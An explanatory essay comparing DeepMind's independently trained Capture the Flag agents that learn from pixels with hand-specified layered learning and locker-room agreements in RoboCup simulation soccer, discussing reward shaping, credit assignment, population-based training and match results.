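# Independent end-to-end learners and hand-engineered decompositions in team games played from pixels

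## Four choices in building a team of game-playing agents

Team games such as soccer and capture the flag are a common test for artificial intelligence because winning them takes several players acting together, none of whom sees the whole field. RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition that began in the 1990s, includes a simulation league in which every player is a computer program on a virtual pitch. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at the company DeepMind, 2018) studies Capture the Flag, a mode of the video game Quake III Arena in which two teams try to carry off each other's flag. The DeepMind programs won more often than strong human players did. Researchers call such programs agents, meaning that they observe their surroundings and choose actions.

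The two projects represent two ways of building a team. In one, each agent learns alone from the image on its own screen, with as little human guidance as possible. In the other, a designer may help by dividing the game into subtasks, supplying a short list of game facts in place of the image, or letting the agents pool information while they train or play. Because a designer can give some of these kinds of help without the others, it is easy to credit one of them with the effect of another.

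### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward, which is a number such as 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In most recent systems the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the numbers inside it.

Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of all later rewards with less weight on distant ones. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, writes it as

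R_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a goal 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of a goal now, and a goal 1,000 steps away for less than a ten-thousandth. Many methods also learn a value function, an estimate of the return to expect from a situation or from a particular action in it.

### A team with partial views

In a team game several agents act at the same moment, each on its own view. The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it, a Dec-POMDP consists of:

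- a set of agents, and a set of states the game can be in;
- for each agent, a set of actions and a set of possible observations;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions;
- the probability of what the agents then observe;
- one reward function, which all the agents share;
- a number of steps, a discount factor, or both.

A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one policy per agent. Each policy maps the agent's own history of observations and actions to its next action. The history matters because a player who saw a teammate on the left two seconds ago should still remember that after turning away. Amato notes that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory.

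Giving each agent its own view makes the best policy much harder to find in principle. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Bernstein, Givan and colleagues gave robot soccer as an example of such a problem and analyzed how computing time grows with problem size. If one controller sees the full state, known algorithms find the best policy in polynomial time. If agents have separate views, no polynomial-time algorithm can exist in general, even for two agents. By Amato's formula, a player with two actions and two possible observations has 128 deterministic policies over three steps, and a pair of such players has 16,384 joint policies. Over ten steps, each player has 2^1023 policies, a 308-digit number. The complexity results apply to finding the exact optimum in the worst case, whereas learning methods are used to find policies that are good but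 not necessarily optimal.

The Dec-POMDP definition leaves out the opposing team. Opponents who play by a fixed rule can count as part of the environment, so the model still applies. In Capture the Flag, the opponents were learning too, so the whole match is a game between two teams with opposite interests. The Dec-POMDP describes only the problem one team faces against given opponents.

### What the contrast bundles together

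Section 1.2 of the supplement to the DeepMind preprint contrasts two ways of building a team, which differ in four decisions. Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that successful RoboCup entries had relied on hand engineering, "human-specified task decompositions", central control of the team, and a small set of numbers as input instead of images. They described their own approach as "end-to-end machine learning of independent reinforcement learners".

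One choice is whether an agent receives pixels or game-state features. Pixels are the image rendered from the agent's own viewpoint, and features are numbers, such as positions, distances and health, that come from the game engine or a model of the world. An agent that starts from pixels has to learn to recognise a teammate before it can learn to pass to one. Features may still give a player a narrow and unreliable view of the field. The RoboCup simulator, for example, sends each player the distance and angle of the objects that player can see, with random noise added.

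Another choice is how to structure the task. A task decomposition divides the game into subtasks such as intercepting, passing and positioning, and it is hand-specified when a designer chooses the division. End-to-end learning instead trains a single system to turn raw input into actions, with no hand-made stages in between. Reward shaping falls between the two. For example, if wins are too rare to learn from, a designer might add a small reward for picking up the flag. This gives the agent some knowledge of the game without prescribing how to get to the flag.

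During play, each agent can choose its own actions, or a central controller can choose for the whole team. A central controller can use everything the players see, but this requires fast, reliable communication. It must also choose among joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of players. Five players with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey with a chapter on multi-agent methods, calls this growth the core difficulty of the field.

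The choice between independent and central also applies to training, before the agents play. An independent learner updates its policy only from its own observations, actions and rewards. Central training uses information from several teammates at once, even if each of them later acts alone. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) classifies methods by whether agents need information from others when they update their policies and whether they need outside information when they play. Three of the four combinations are in use. The fourth, independent training with central control, makes little sense because a single decision-maker for the team has to learn from the whole team's information. The DeepMind sentence mentions central control in RoboCup but not central training, while its contrasting word "independent" has to cover both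 control and training.

Research in RoboCup shows that these choices can be made separately. In *Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Soccer Keepaway*, Stone, Sutton and Kuhlmann (2005) studied a practice game in which one side tries to hold on to the ball. Each player learned for itself when to keep the ball and when to pass. The simulator's rules required this, because the players ran as separate processes, could not send one another their experiences or policies, and had no member who could decide for the team. The keepaway players were therefore as independent in training and control as the Capture the Flag agents, but their input and task structure differed. With three players against two, each learner worked from 13 distances and angles and chose among ready-made skills, such as passing to a given teammate, which the researchers had adapted from an earlier RoboCup team. Keepaway results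 are therefore evidence about features and hand-written skills, but not about central control.

### Changing teammates and shared results

An independent learner treats its teammates as part of the environment, like the walls or the ball. Any single-agent method then works without modification, but the teammates are also learning, so their behavior changes during training.

Suppose a midfielder learns to pass long to the left because a certain teammate usually runs there. The teammate then learns that the right side is open and runs there instead. The pass now fails, although neither the rules nor the midfielder's behavior has changed. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. Amato describes it for independent Q-learning, in which each agent estimates the return of each of its own actions. Those estimates are in effect averages over what its teammates did during training. If the teammates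 stopped learning, the agent would face an ordinary single-agent problem, but while they keep learning, its estimates may never converge.

How much this hurts depends on the method. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to raise the return, still reach a local optimum under mild conditions, provided all the agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time on the same matches. Early independent versions of deep Q-learning fared worse. They learned from random samples of stored past experience, a standard technique for single agents, but performed better with the store switched off. Amato's explanation is that each agent drew different samples, so teammates were no longer learning from the same events.

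Stability doesn't guarantee coordination either. Two defenders might do well if they go the same way and badly if they split. Each may correctly judge left and right to be equally good, but neither can predict the other's choice from its own estimates.

The other difficulty is the reward. When a team wins, every member receives the same reward, including one that stood idle, and training then makes idling a little more likely. *LangMARL* (2026) defines credit assignment as the problem of deriving a learning signal for each agent from a reward that the team shares. Rewarding each player for its own performance avoids this problem but may create another, since a forward rewarded only for its own goals has little reason to pass. Credit assignment is also harder when the reward comes late. In Capture the Flag, as Jaderberg and colleagues point out, an agent takes thousands of actions before receiving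 a single win or loss signal, so the learner has to work out which moments mattered as well as which players.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists non-stationarity and credit assignment first among the difficulties of multi-agent learning, and titles its section on independent learning "useful but dangerous". The usual remedy is central training, for instance with a critic, a learned evaluator that takes the whole team's situation as input during training and is not used during play.

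### What counts as central training

Authors disagree about what "centralised training" covers. Amato knows of no formal definition and counts any information or coordination during learning that the agents will lack in play. *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperative teaming strategies* (2026) describes the typical case more narrowly, as extra information about the global state of the game. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply the term to agents that only share one network. Every agent's experience updates the same weights, but each agent feeds in only its own observation, and nothing in the training evaluates the team's actions jointly.

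The label "independent" is no more reliable. Independent PPO, a popular algorithm whose name suggests that each agent learns alone, normally has all agents share a network, so Amato does not class the standard version as strictly decentralised. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020), one of the papers behind the algorithm, describes central training as a setting in which agents may share policies and experiences.

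From here on, "independent learner" is used strictly for an agent that learns only from its own observations, actions and rewards. Agents that share a network therefore count as centrally trained, because one player's experience changes every player's policy. Sharing only weights is a weak form of central training and needs separate mention, because results from such agents provide little evidence about methods that evaluate each player's action using what the others saw and did.

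The Capture the Flag agents do not perfectly fit the strict sense. Each learned from the matches it played, but DeepMind trained 30 of them in parallel and replaced weak ones with altered copies of stronger ones, a procedure called population-based training. Each copy starts with what another agent learned, which would probably count as a central element on Amato's wide view. Jaderberg and colleagues call their agents independent, which is accurate for how each agent learned from its matches but not for the selection among agents.

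## The case for independent learners from pixels: Capture the Flag

A designer who divides soccer into intercepting, passing and positioning has to start again for the next game. Supporters of independent learning from pixels hope to avoid that work. Almost every video game has a screen, a controller and a score, so a method that needs nothing else should carry over to other games. Jaderberg and colleagues argued that their Capture the Flag system makes "minimal assumptions about the game structure" and should therefore suit many kinds of multi-agent problem. Their agents had no model of the environment or of the other players, had no examples of human play to copy, and could communicate only through their actions in the game.

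The case for independent learners depends on how well the agents played and how much human knowledge of the game went into training them. The match results are strong, but the amount of human knowledge is harder to judge because it is spread across several parts of the system, including the rewards, the maps and some extra training tasks.

### The game and the controls

To score, a player picks up the opposing team's flag by touching it at that team's base, carries it home and runs into their own flag. The capture counts only if the player's own flag is at its base, so a team whose flag has been taken must recover it before scoring. Players can tag opponents with a gadget that fires discs. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and reappears at their base after a delay. A dropped flag returns to its base at once if a player from the team that owns it touches it, but an opponent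 who touches it picks it up and can keep carrying it. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

Each agent receives a color image of 84 × 84 pixels, or 21,168 numbers, 15 times a second. The image shows the game from the agent's own position, along with on-screen information about its team, its shield and the flags. For every image, the agent picks one of 540 actions. Each action combines one of five horizontal turns (small or large in either direction, or none), three options each for looking up or down, stepping sideways and moving forward or back, and a choice of whether to tag and whether to jump (5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 540). The game repeats the chosen action for four frames, and an agent makes 4,500 decisions in a five-minute match.

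The map, including the positions of walls and flags, changes from match to match, so an agent would gain little by memorizing a route. For indoor matches, a program places rectangular rooms on a grid of 13 × 13 or 17 × 17 cells, fills the gaps with corridors, removes dead ends, and joins one half of the map to a reversed copy of itself so that neither team has the better side. The researchers also generated 1,000 hilly outdoor maps with rocks and cacti, and reserved ten of them for evaluation.

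### Rewards within matches and selection across them

For most of a match, the win is too far off for an agent to learn from. DeepMind used a discount factor γ of 0.99, which reduces a win to about 1% of its full value 30 seconds before the end and to practically nothing at the start.

The researchers therefore gave each agent more frequent rewards, for events such as picking up a flag. They did not fix the size of these rewards. A selection process adjusted them over the course of training, favoring agents whose teams won. Jaderberg and colleagues described this as two linked objectives. The inner one is what agent p learns to maximize during its matches:

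J_inner = E[ Σ_t γ^t w_p(ρ_{p,t}) ]

Here ρ_{p,t} is the game event that agent p registers at step t, and w_p is a table that gives the agent's own reward for each kind of event. E means the average over maps, teammates and opponents. The outer objective is the result that the selection process tries to improve:

J_outer = P(agent p's team wins)

The outer process can change the reward table w_p and the agent's hyperparameters, which are settings of the learning procedure such as the size of each update. It does not directly choose individual actions.

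The event rewards matter so much because discounting leaves a distant capture with little value. Suppose an agent's reward table gives 2 for picking up the flag and 4 for capturing it, and the agent picks up the flag at step 100 and captures it at step 400. Discounted to the start of the match, the pickup is worth 2 × 0.99^100, or about 0.73, and the capture is worth 4 × 0.99^400, or about 0.07. The pickup makes up about nine-tenths of the return, although only the capture scores. Without the pickup reward, the agent would have very little reason to set out for the enemy base.

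The table covers 13 events. The researchers chose a starting sign for each one, positive for good events and negative for bad ones. They used Quake III Arena's own point scheme for comparison.

| Event | Starting sign | Quake's own points |
|---|---|---|
| Agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| Agent picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| Agent returns its team's flag | + | 1 |
| Agent tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
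| Agent tags an opponent without the flag | + | 1 |
| Teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| Teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| Teammate returns the team's flag | + | 0 |
| Opponent tags the agent while it has the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponent tags the agent while it has no flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents pick up the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents return their flag | − | 0 |

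Each agent's initial rewards had these signs and random sizes between 0.1 and 10. The sizes changed during selection. Early in training, the agents had a large reward for picking up the opposing flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty when the opposing team captured a flag both doubled.

### Two networks at different speeds

DeepMind called its design the FTW agent, for "For The Win". Each image passes through a convolutional network, a standard type of network for processing images. The output goes to a pair of recurrent networks, which carry a summary of earlier steps forward. One updates at every step, while the other updates at an interval that starts between 5 and 20 steps, or between a third of a second and 1.3 seconds of play.

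The slow network produces a forecast of z, a list of numbers that summarizes the agent's situation and from which the agent chooses its action. The fast network revises that forecast as new images arrive. Training then maximizes

E_Q[R_t] − D_KL(Q ‖ P)

where R_t is the return, P is the slow network's forecast and Q is the fast network's revised version. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q departs from P and is zero when they agree. Departing from the forecast therefore has a cost, which is worth paying only when it brings in more reward. An agent running home along a corridor with the flag should keep going when a new picture appears on the wall, but should change course when an opponent steps out ahead. The intended effect is steadier sequences of actions and better use of memory. The agent also has an external memory, a separate store that it can write to and read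 from during a match.

This structure builds in the assumption that some things in the game change more slowly than others. It isn't a task decomposition, because nobody gave the slow network a job such as attacking or defending. Adding even slower layers made little difference.

At each step, the network receives the agent's last action and last reward as well as the image. An agent can therefore get information about events out of its sight, such as a teammate's capture, from its rewards, which is why Jaderberg and colleagues described the input as pixels and game points instead of pixels alone.

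Two auxiliary tasks helped the network learn to interpret images. In reward prediction, it learned to predict a reward from a sequence of three observations. In pixel control, it learned which actions change parts of the image the most. Both tasks gave the agent something to learn from during the long stretches without events, although neither taught it how to play.

### Training 30 agents together

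In Capture the Flag, 1,920 parallel processes ran two-against-two matches among the 30 agents. Every 100 steps, each process sent a player's observations, actions and rewards to that agent's learner, which updated the agent's network from batches of 32 of these 100-step sequences. No learner used a teammate's observations or actions.

Each agent trained for about two billion steps, or roughly 450,000 five-minute matches. That is about 4.3 years of continuous play per agent, and about 128 years for the whole population. A member of a human team could not practice for nearly that long, so we can learn little from the results about how quickly independent learners learn.

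Partners changed with every match. Jaderberg told Lu (2019), in *DeepMind's AI gamer is a better teammate than human players*, that fixed pairs had led to slacking, since one agent could become "a freeloader" and sit in a corner. This is an example of the credit assignment problem. Random pairing makes an idle agent more likely to lose, because its next partner may not be good enough to win alone.

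Random pairing still needs a measure of skill, since a match between very unequal teams teaches little. The researchers adapted the Elo rating from chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning. For teams they added up the players' ratings:

P(blue beats red) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(B − R)/400))

where B and R are the two teams' totals. Take two players rated 1,600 against two rated 1,500. The totals are 3,200 and 3,000, the difference is 200, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, so the blue team wins 1/1.32, or about 76% of the time. With one player on each side, the same ratings would give 64%.

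Adding the ratings assumes that a player contributes the same amount whoever the partner is. Two excellent defenders would rate as highly as an excellent defender and an equally good attacker, even if the two defenders never scored. This is a real limitation for selecting agents, because the selection process never favors a pair for playing well together. The ratings also can't represent a circle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A.

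To set up a match, the system drew one agent at random and then three others, with the weight of each candidate depending on p, the first agent's estimated chance of beating it:

weight ∝ exp(−(p − 0.5)² / (2σ²)), with σ = 1/6

A candidate of equal skill (p = 0.5) has a relative weight of 1, which falls to about 0.30 at p = 0.76 and about 0.06 at p = 0.9. Close matches were therefore common, but uneven ones still occurred. The system then assigned the four agents to teams at random, so any two could be teammates or opponents.

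### Copying and mutation

Population-based training optimizes the outer objective. From time to time, the system compares two agents from the population, using their ratings to estimate how a team of two copies of one would do against two copies of the other. If the gap is large enough, the system replaces the weaker agent's network, reward table and hyperparameters with copies of the stronger one's. Each inherited value then has a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down, except for the slow network's interval, for which the system draws a new value. The altered agent plays at least 1,000 matches before it can change again, which gives it time to learn under its new rewards.

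The preprint is unclear about how large the rating gap must be before a weaker agent copies a stronger one. It requires a win probability of "less than 70%", which read literally would cover every pair, because the weaker agent's chance is always below half. IEEE Spectrum's *deep mind gets software agents to work together*, published the day the *Science* paper appeared, explained the rule as a ratio, with the weaker agent copying the stronger if its chances of winning are less than 70% as high. The weaker agent's chance would then have to be below 41%, which corresponds to a gap of about 31 rating points per player. The rule could also mean that the stronger agent must have at least a 70% chance, which takes a gap of about 74 points. The wider gap would make copying rarer and leave the population more varied.

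Variety matters because the agents train with one another. If copying is too frequent, they all become similar to a single successful agent and stop encountering unfamiliar styles of play. Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that their system's limitations include the difficulty of keeping the population diverse and its greedy selection, which favors agents that win now over ones that might become better later.

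### Which parts of the design mattered

To find out what each part contributed, the researchers trained reduced versions of the agent, a procedure known as ablation. There were five configurations:

- self-play, in which a single policy controls all four players, with a reward only for winning or losing;
- self-play with Quake's own points as the reward;
- a population of agents with Quake's points;
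- a population with evolved rewards but without the two-speed network;
- the full FTW agent.

Agents trained by self-play on the win signal alone stayed close to the rating of an agent acting at random. Agents trained by self-play with Quake's points improved, but leveled off below strong human players. The full agent reached a rating of 1,600, compared with 1,300 for strong humans and 1,050 for average ones (Synced, 2019). In the training curve published in *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), the agents passed the average human after about 100,000 matches and the strong human after about 180,000, or roughly one year and 1.7 years of play.

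The win-only agent's failure is good evidence that this particular learner needed more frequent rewards, but weaker evidence about learning from wins in general. A discount factor of 0.99 shrank the final reward to almost nothing for most of the match, and the agent also trained without a population.

All five versions played from pixels, and none used a critic with access to the whole team's situation. The ablations therefore show which additions made these learners stronger, but not whether game-state features or central training would have produced equally good players with less practice. They also don't isolate the effect of training agents independently. In the self-play versions, one network learned from the experience of all four players, which is a weak form of central training. Moving to a population gave the agents separate networks but also introduced varied partners and selection,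 so the comparison can't separate the effects of these changes.

### Matches against people

The main test was five tournaments of eight people each. All 40 participants had experience with first-person video games. They read the rules, played two practice matches against scripted bots, and then played seven matches each, with teammates and opponents chosen at random from the humans and agents. Participants could not talk to one another, and nobody told them which players were agents. The maps were new to everyone.

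Teams of two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per match than teams of two FTW agents. Humans beat two agents only when partnered with an agent, and then 5% of the time. The ratings give a similar figure. By the formula, an agent with a strong human beats two agents about 15% of the time, and an agent with an average human about 4%. The researchers counted the top fifth of participants as strong, so the weighted average is about 6%. This suggests that adding up individual ratings was not badly wrong, though it isn't an independent test of the formula because the ratings drew on the same tournament. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

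The conditions favored the agents in one respect, because the human teammates had just met and couldn't speak to each other. A separate study therefore used two professional games testers, who could talk freely and play repeatedly against a fixed pair of agents. On one complex map that the agents had not trained on, the testers were winning consistently after six hours. They played exploratory matches to learn which routes the agents preferred, drew maps of them, and coordinated their own flag runs to avoid the agents. When the map changed with every match, the testers could not find a reliable strategy. After 12 hours of practice they won 25% of matches and drew 6.3%, so the agents won about 69%.

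The fixed-map result shows a weakness that the tournament could not reveal. The agents had stable habits and did not go on learning while the testers studied them. Changing the maps protected them because the testers could no longer use what they had learned about the agents' routes. Training against more varied opponents may help too. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* reports that agents trained against larger populations of opponents in two simple games were harder to exploit, measured by how long a new attacker had to train before it could beat them. Those games were far simpler than Capture the Flag, where the agents were trained in a population of 30 and two testers still learned to exploit them in six hours.

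### Speed and accuracy

An agent might also win with little strategy or teamwork because it aims and reacts faster than a human. The FTW agents hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for humans. They attempted a tag an average of 258 milliseconds after an opponent came into view, while humans took 559. Humans had advantages too, including a sharper image, more frequent frames and finer control. These may explain why 17% of human tags were at long range, compared with 0.5% of the agents' tags.

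Jaderberg and colleagues tested how much tagging accuracy mattered by discarding some of the agents' tags at random, without retraining them. At about 40% accuracy, slightly below the human level, the agents still won 90% of their matches, compared with nearly all of them at full accuracy. Slowing the agents' successful tags by the same method had no effect on winning up to an average of 375 milliseconds, but at 448 milliseconds the win rate fell to 85%. All these matches were against scripted bots of medium strength. An agent with much worse aim can still beat a weak opponent, so the tests don't settle how much aim mattered against people. At human-level accuracy, the agents beat those bots more often than humans did, but their average margin in flags was about the same.

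DeepMind later made the comparison fairer by training new agents that saw events with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds. Jaderberg and colleagues report that strong human players won 21% of the time against these agents, intermediate players 12% and the professional testers 30%. The delayed agents tagged about as often as humans did but captured, picked up and recovered flags more often.

The delay's apparent effect depends on the comparison. The testers had won 25% of matches on changing maps against the original agents, so their win rate rose only slightly when the agents were delayed. The effect looks larger for strong players. The ratings of 1,600 for the agents and 1,300 for strong humans imply that two strong humans would beat two undelayed agents only about 3% of the time, although this figure is calculated from the rating formula, not counted from matches. Fast reactions probably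 explain part of the agents' original advantage, but not all of it.

### What the designers supplied

In their 2019 article, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that the agents learned everything from "a single reinforcement signal per match", namely whether their team had won. This describes the outer objective, but the agents' networks learned from the 13 events. The researchers chose these events and decided which were good and which were bad. Three of the positive events are successes by a teammate, so from the first match, before any selection, an agent could earn reward when its partner captured a flag. Anyone who claims that cooperation emerged without a designer rewarding it has to take these three events into account.

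Each reward also kept its starting sign, because raising or lowering a number by 20% never changes its sign. Selection could make a reward very small but could not reverse it. Mutation was also slow. Agents played at least 1,000 matches between changes, so a line of agents could go through at most about 450 rounds of mutation. Each round had a 5% chance of changing a given reward, so a reward would change at most about 22 times on average. Much of the variety in the reward tables must therefore have come from the random starting sizes.

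The agents also had help that didn't come from the reward. The auxiliary tasks gave the network a training signal unrelated to winning. The researchers reduced a continuous range of turns to five options. The map generator supplied a practically endless series of fair, solvable maps. It also made the red team's base red, the blue team's base blue, corridors yellow and other rooms grey, so an agent could tell from a patch of wall what kind of place it was in. This makes it easier to learn something useful from pixels than it would be on a map with arbitrary decoration.

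Defenders of the approach can reply that most of this help is slight. The game already registers points for these events, and anyone who has read the rules knows that being tagged is bad. The hard part of reward shaping is deciding how much each event should count, because a badly balanced scheme produces agents that chase tags and ignore the flag. The FTW system used selection to set those weights. In a version of the game without opponents, agents with evolved rewards scored 23 flags per match, while agents with Quake's own points scored 14 with the same population training and single-speed network.

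This comparison supports the reply only in part, because it changes both which events are rewarded and whether the reward sizes evolve. Quake's scheme gives no points for seven of the 13 events, including all the bad ones, so an agent trained on it loses nothing when opponents capture its flag. The evolved agents were penalized for that from the beginning. A population whose rewards had the same 13 signs but fixed sizes would have shown how much of the gain came from evolution and how much from the longer list, but none of the five configurations had such rewards. Quake's points were also designed for human players, and a scheme tuned for training might have done better.

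"Learned from winning alone" therefore describes the selection process accurately, but not the agents. The claim that the method makes few assumptions is better supported, particularly in comparison with robot soccer. The keepaway players that Stone and colleagues trained began with ready-made skills, whereas no one gave an FTW agent a skill, role or position. Its designers gave it a list of good and bad outcomes, and it had to learn how to achieve or avoid them.

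### Whether the method carried over

If the method makes few assumptions, it should also work in other games. DeepMind first extended it to the full version of Quake III Arena, which has professionally designed maps, more gadgets and additional game modes such as Harvester. By May 2019, Jaderberg and colleagues described the agents as competitive across several modes and "starting to challenge" the company's own researchers in test matches. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the game engine and basic movements were the same. They also credited population-based multi-agent training as part of the foundation of AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. However, AlphaStar played one against one, so its success is not evidence about teams of independent learners.

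The FTW agents coped with new maps, new partners and team sizes from one to four after training only in pairs, but they could not play other games. DeepMind (2021) listed Capture the Flag among the successes of reinforcement learning that had required separate training for each game. That same year, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* described a DeepMind agent that trained on 700,000 games, none of them Capture the Flag, and could then play a simple version of it with colored cubes as flags. This ability came from training on a much wider range of games. The FTW method could be applied to a new game, but that still meant drawing up a new list of events, marking each as good or bad, finding or generating enough maps, and training the population again from the beginning.

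## The case for hand-specified decomposition: robot soccer

In the 1990s, robot soccer researchers argued that players in such a complex game need more help than the FTW agents later got. They divided soccer into subtasks, trained players on some of these one at a time, and wrote much of the remaining behavior by hand. Teams built this way won RoboCup simulation titles in 1998, 1999 and 2014. It is harder to tell how much the division into subtasks contributed, because these teams also contained a lot of hand-written soccer knowledge.

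### Why Stone and Veloso divided the game

In the simulation league, each side's 11 player programs connect to the soccer server, a program that runs the match. A player can dash, turn or kick once every 100 milliseconds, or up to 6,000 times in a ten-minute match. Visual information arrives about every 150 milliseconds, so players sometimes act on an old view. They normally see only a 90-degree cone, and their measurements become less accurate with distance. All 22 players share one low-capacity communication channel, and their messages may not arrive.

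Given these conditions, Stone (1998) concluded in *Layered Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* that nobody could write all the players' behaviors and interactions directly, so the team would have to learn some of them. Stone also assumed that players could not learn an effective mapping straight from their sensors to their actions, even if they stored past states of the game. Stone therefore proposed that a designer choose the subtasks and use machine learning for those that were hard to write.

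Stone and Veloso (2000), in *Layered Learning*, made this into a general method with four principles:

- Existing algorithms cannot feasibly learn a mapping directly from inputs to outputs.
- A designer supplies a hierarchy of subtasks, starting with the simplest.
- Machine learning uses data to train or adapt the player's behavior, separately at each level.
- The result of learning at one level feeds into learning at the next.

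The first principle is a claim about the algorithms available in 2000, so better algorithms or faster computers could make it out of date. The FTW agents later learned to play a different team game from images, but each played about 450,000 practice matches. That is far more than a soccer researcher could run in the 1990s, when a single simulated match took many seconds or minutes.

### Two attempts to evolve a whole team

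Stone and Veloso supported the first principle with the results of two teams that had tried to work without a decomposition. Both teams used genetic programming, in which a computer tests a population of programs, keeps the better ones, and makes new programs by swapping pieces of code between them and randomly changing others.

Luke, Hohn and colleagues (1997), in *Co-evolving Soccer Softbot Team Coordination with Genetic Programming*, describe the earlier attempt, from the University of Maryland. According to Stone and Veloso, the Maryland researchers set out to evolve the complete team but scaled back and wrote the low-level skills by hand. Their players won two of their four games at RoboCup-97 and went out in the second round. Luke, in *Genetic Programming Produced Competitive Soccer Softbot Teams for RoboCup97*, describes the same result more favorably. Every other entry used hand-written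 cooperative decision-making, and the evolved team beat its first two opponents.

The other attempt, Andre and Teller's *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999), was meant to disprove Stone and Veloso's 1998 claim that it was "futile to try to learn intelligent behaviors straight from the primitives" of the soccer server. Each team consisted of 11 evolving programs, one per player, and eight evolving subroutines that all the players shared. A scoring rule ranked achievements, from getting near the ball and kicking it to scoring and winning, and each counted for more than all the lower ones combined. Teams also had to pass increasingly hard tests, scoring first on an empty pitch within 30 seconds, then against players who stood still and kicked the ball away, and then against the 1997 champions. Like the FTW agents' 13 events, this scheme specified what counted as progress but not how to achieve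 it.

Darwin United won one game, lost one and drew one at RoboCup-98. It did not get past the first round, and 17 of the other 33 teams placed above it. It drew with the group winner, helped by an offside trap that had evolved in training against the 1997 champions.

These results are weaker evidence than Stone and Veloso suggest. They wrote that the Darwin United players learned directly from their sensory input, but Andre and Teller had given the first generation hand-written subroutines for running to the ball and kicking it. The subroutines took about two hours to write, and evolution could change them. Neither team was therefore a full test of learning without human-made skills. Two groups who wanted to avoid human help both found they needed some for basic ball handling, which supports the case for dividing the game at that level but doesn't show that passing and positioning need the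 same treatment. A middling finish for a team with so little built-in soccer knowledge could also count as encouraging.

### How one layer feeds the next

Layered learning describes each subtask, or layer, with five items:

L_i = (F_i, O_i, T_i, M_i, h_i)

- F_i is the set of input features.
- O_i is the set of possible outputs.
- T_i is the set of training examples, each of which pairs an input with an output.
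- M_i is the learning algorithm.
- h_i is the function from inputs to outputs that the algorithm learns.

The designer chooses the features, the outputs, the algorithm and how to collect examples, and only the function h_i is learned. That function must affect the next layer in at least one of three ways. It can help produce the next layer's training examples, supply some of its input features, or rule out some of its possible outputs. Stone and Veloso used all three in their soccer players, which learned to intercept the ball, then to judge whether a pass would succeed, and then to choose a pass.

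A defender learned to intercept the ball by practicing in front of a goal while a forward took repeated shots. The defender moved at random and recorded the cases in which it stopped the ball. From these examples, a small neural network learned what angle to turn, given the ball's distance and angle and its distance a quarter of a second earlier. The defender stopped 63% of shots on goal with 100 examples and 91% with about 750, after which more examples didn't help. A method that calculated the interception did about as well, but the researchers chose learning because collecting examples was easier than tuning the skill by hand.

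**Pass evaluation.** A passer faced three teammates and four opponents in random positions. The intended receiver and all the opponents used the interception skill from the layer below, so the training examples reflected how well players could reach a ball. The learning algorithm built a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, from 174 features of the players' positions. Stone and Veloso did not select these features carefully, because the algorithm could ignore irrelevant ones.

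When the passer chose a teammate at random, 51% of passes succeeded. When it used the tree's predictions, 65% did, although it still had to pass when the tree predicted that all three options would fail. The improvement was largest when the tree was most confident. Of 5,000 passes, 1,050 were in the highest confidence band, and 79% of those succeeded. Most of the rest were in the next band, where 63% succeeded.

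A player also had to learn pass selection, or which pass helps the team to score, because the safest pass is often not the most useful one. Using the position of everyone on the pitch would have made this very hard to learn, so Stone and Veloso gave the player only its own rough position and the decision tree's rating of each possible pass. The tree also removed any pass it predicted would fail, and the player then chose between shooting and the remaining passes.

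Players learned this layer by reinforcement learning during full games, each from the long-term effects of its own actions. Their training was therefore much like that of the independent learners in Capture the Flag, but their problem was far simpler. Over about 160 ten-minute games, a team that learned this way outscored an otherwise identical team that passed at random. Random passing is a weak baseline, though, and the experiment doesn't show whether learning was better than a sensible hand-written rule.

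### The locker-room agreement

These layers cover how to reach the ball and what to do with it, but most players are away from the ball at any given moment. In *Layered Learning and Flexible Teamwork in RoboCup Simulation Agents*, Stone and Veloso organize the rest of the team through what they call a locker-room agreement, a set of conventions that every player knows before the match starts. A team could in principle work out such an agreement by automatic planning, but they wrote theirs into the program.

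The agreement defined roles, formations and set plays. A role had a home position on the pitch and a range within which the player could move toward the ball or mark an opponent. A formation was a set of roles. The team had several formations, from a defensive one with eight defenders and no forwards to an attacking one with two defenders and four forwards. Players could exchange roles during a match. Set plays specified where players should go and whom they should pass to at kickoffs, corners and similar restarts.

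The players could coordinate a change of formation without talking. Under the agreement, they would attack if they were losing near the end and defend if they were winning. Each player kept track of the time and score independently, so they all switched together.

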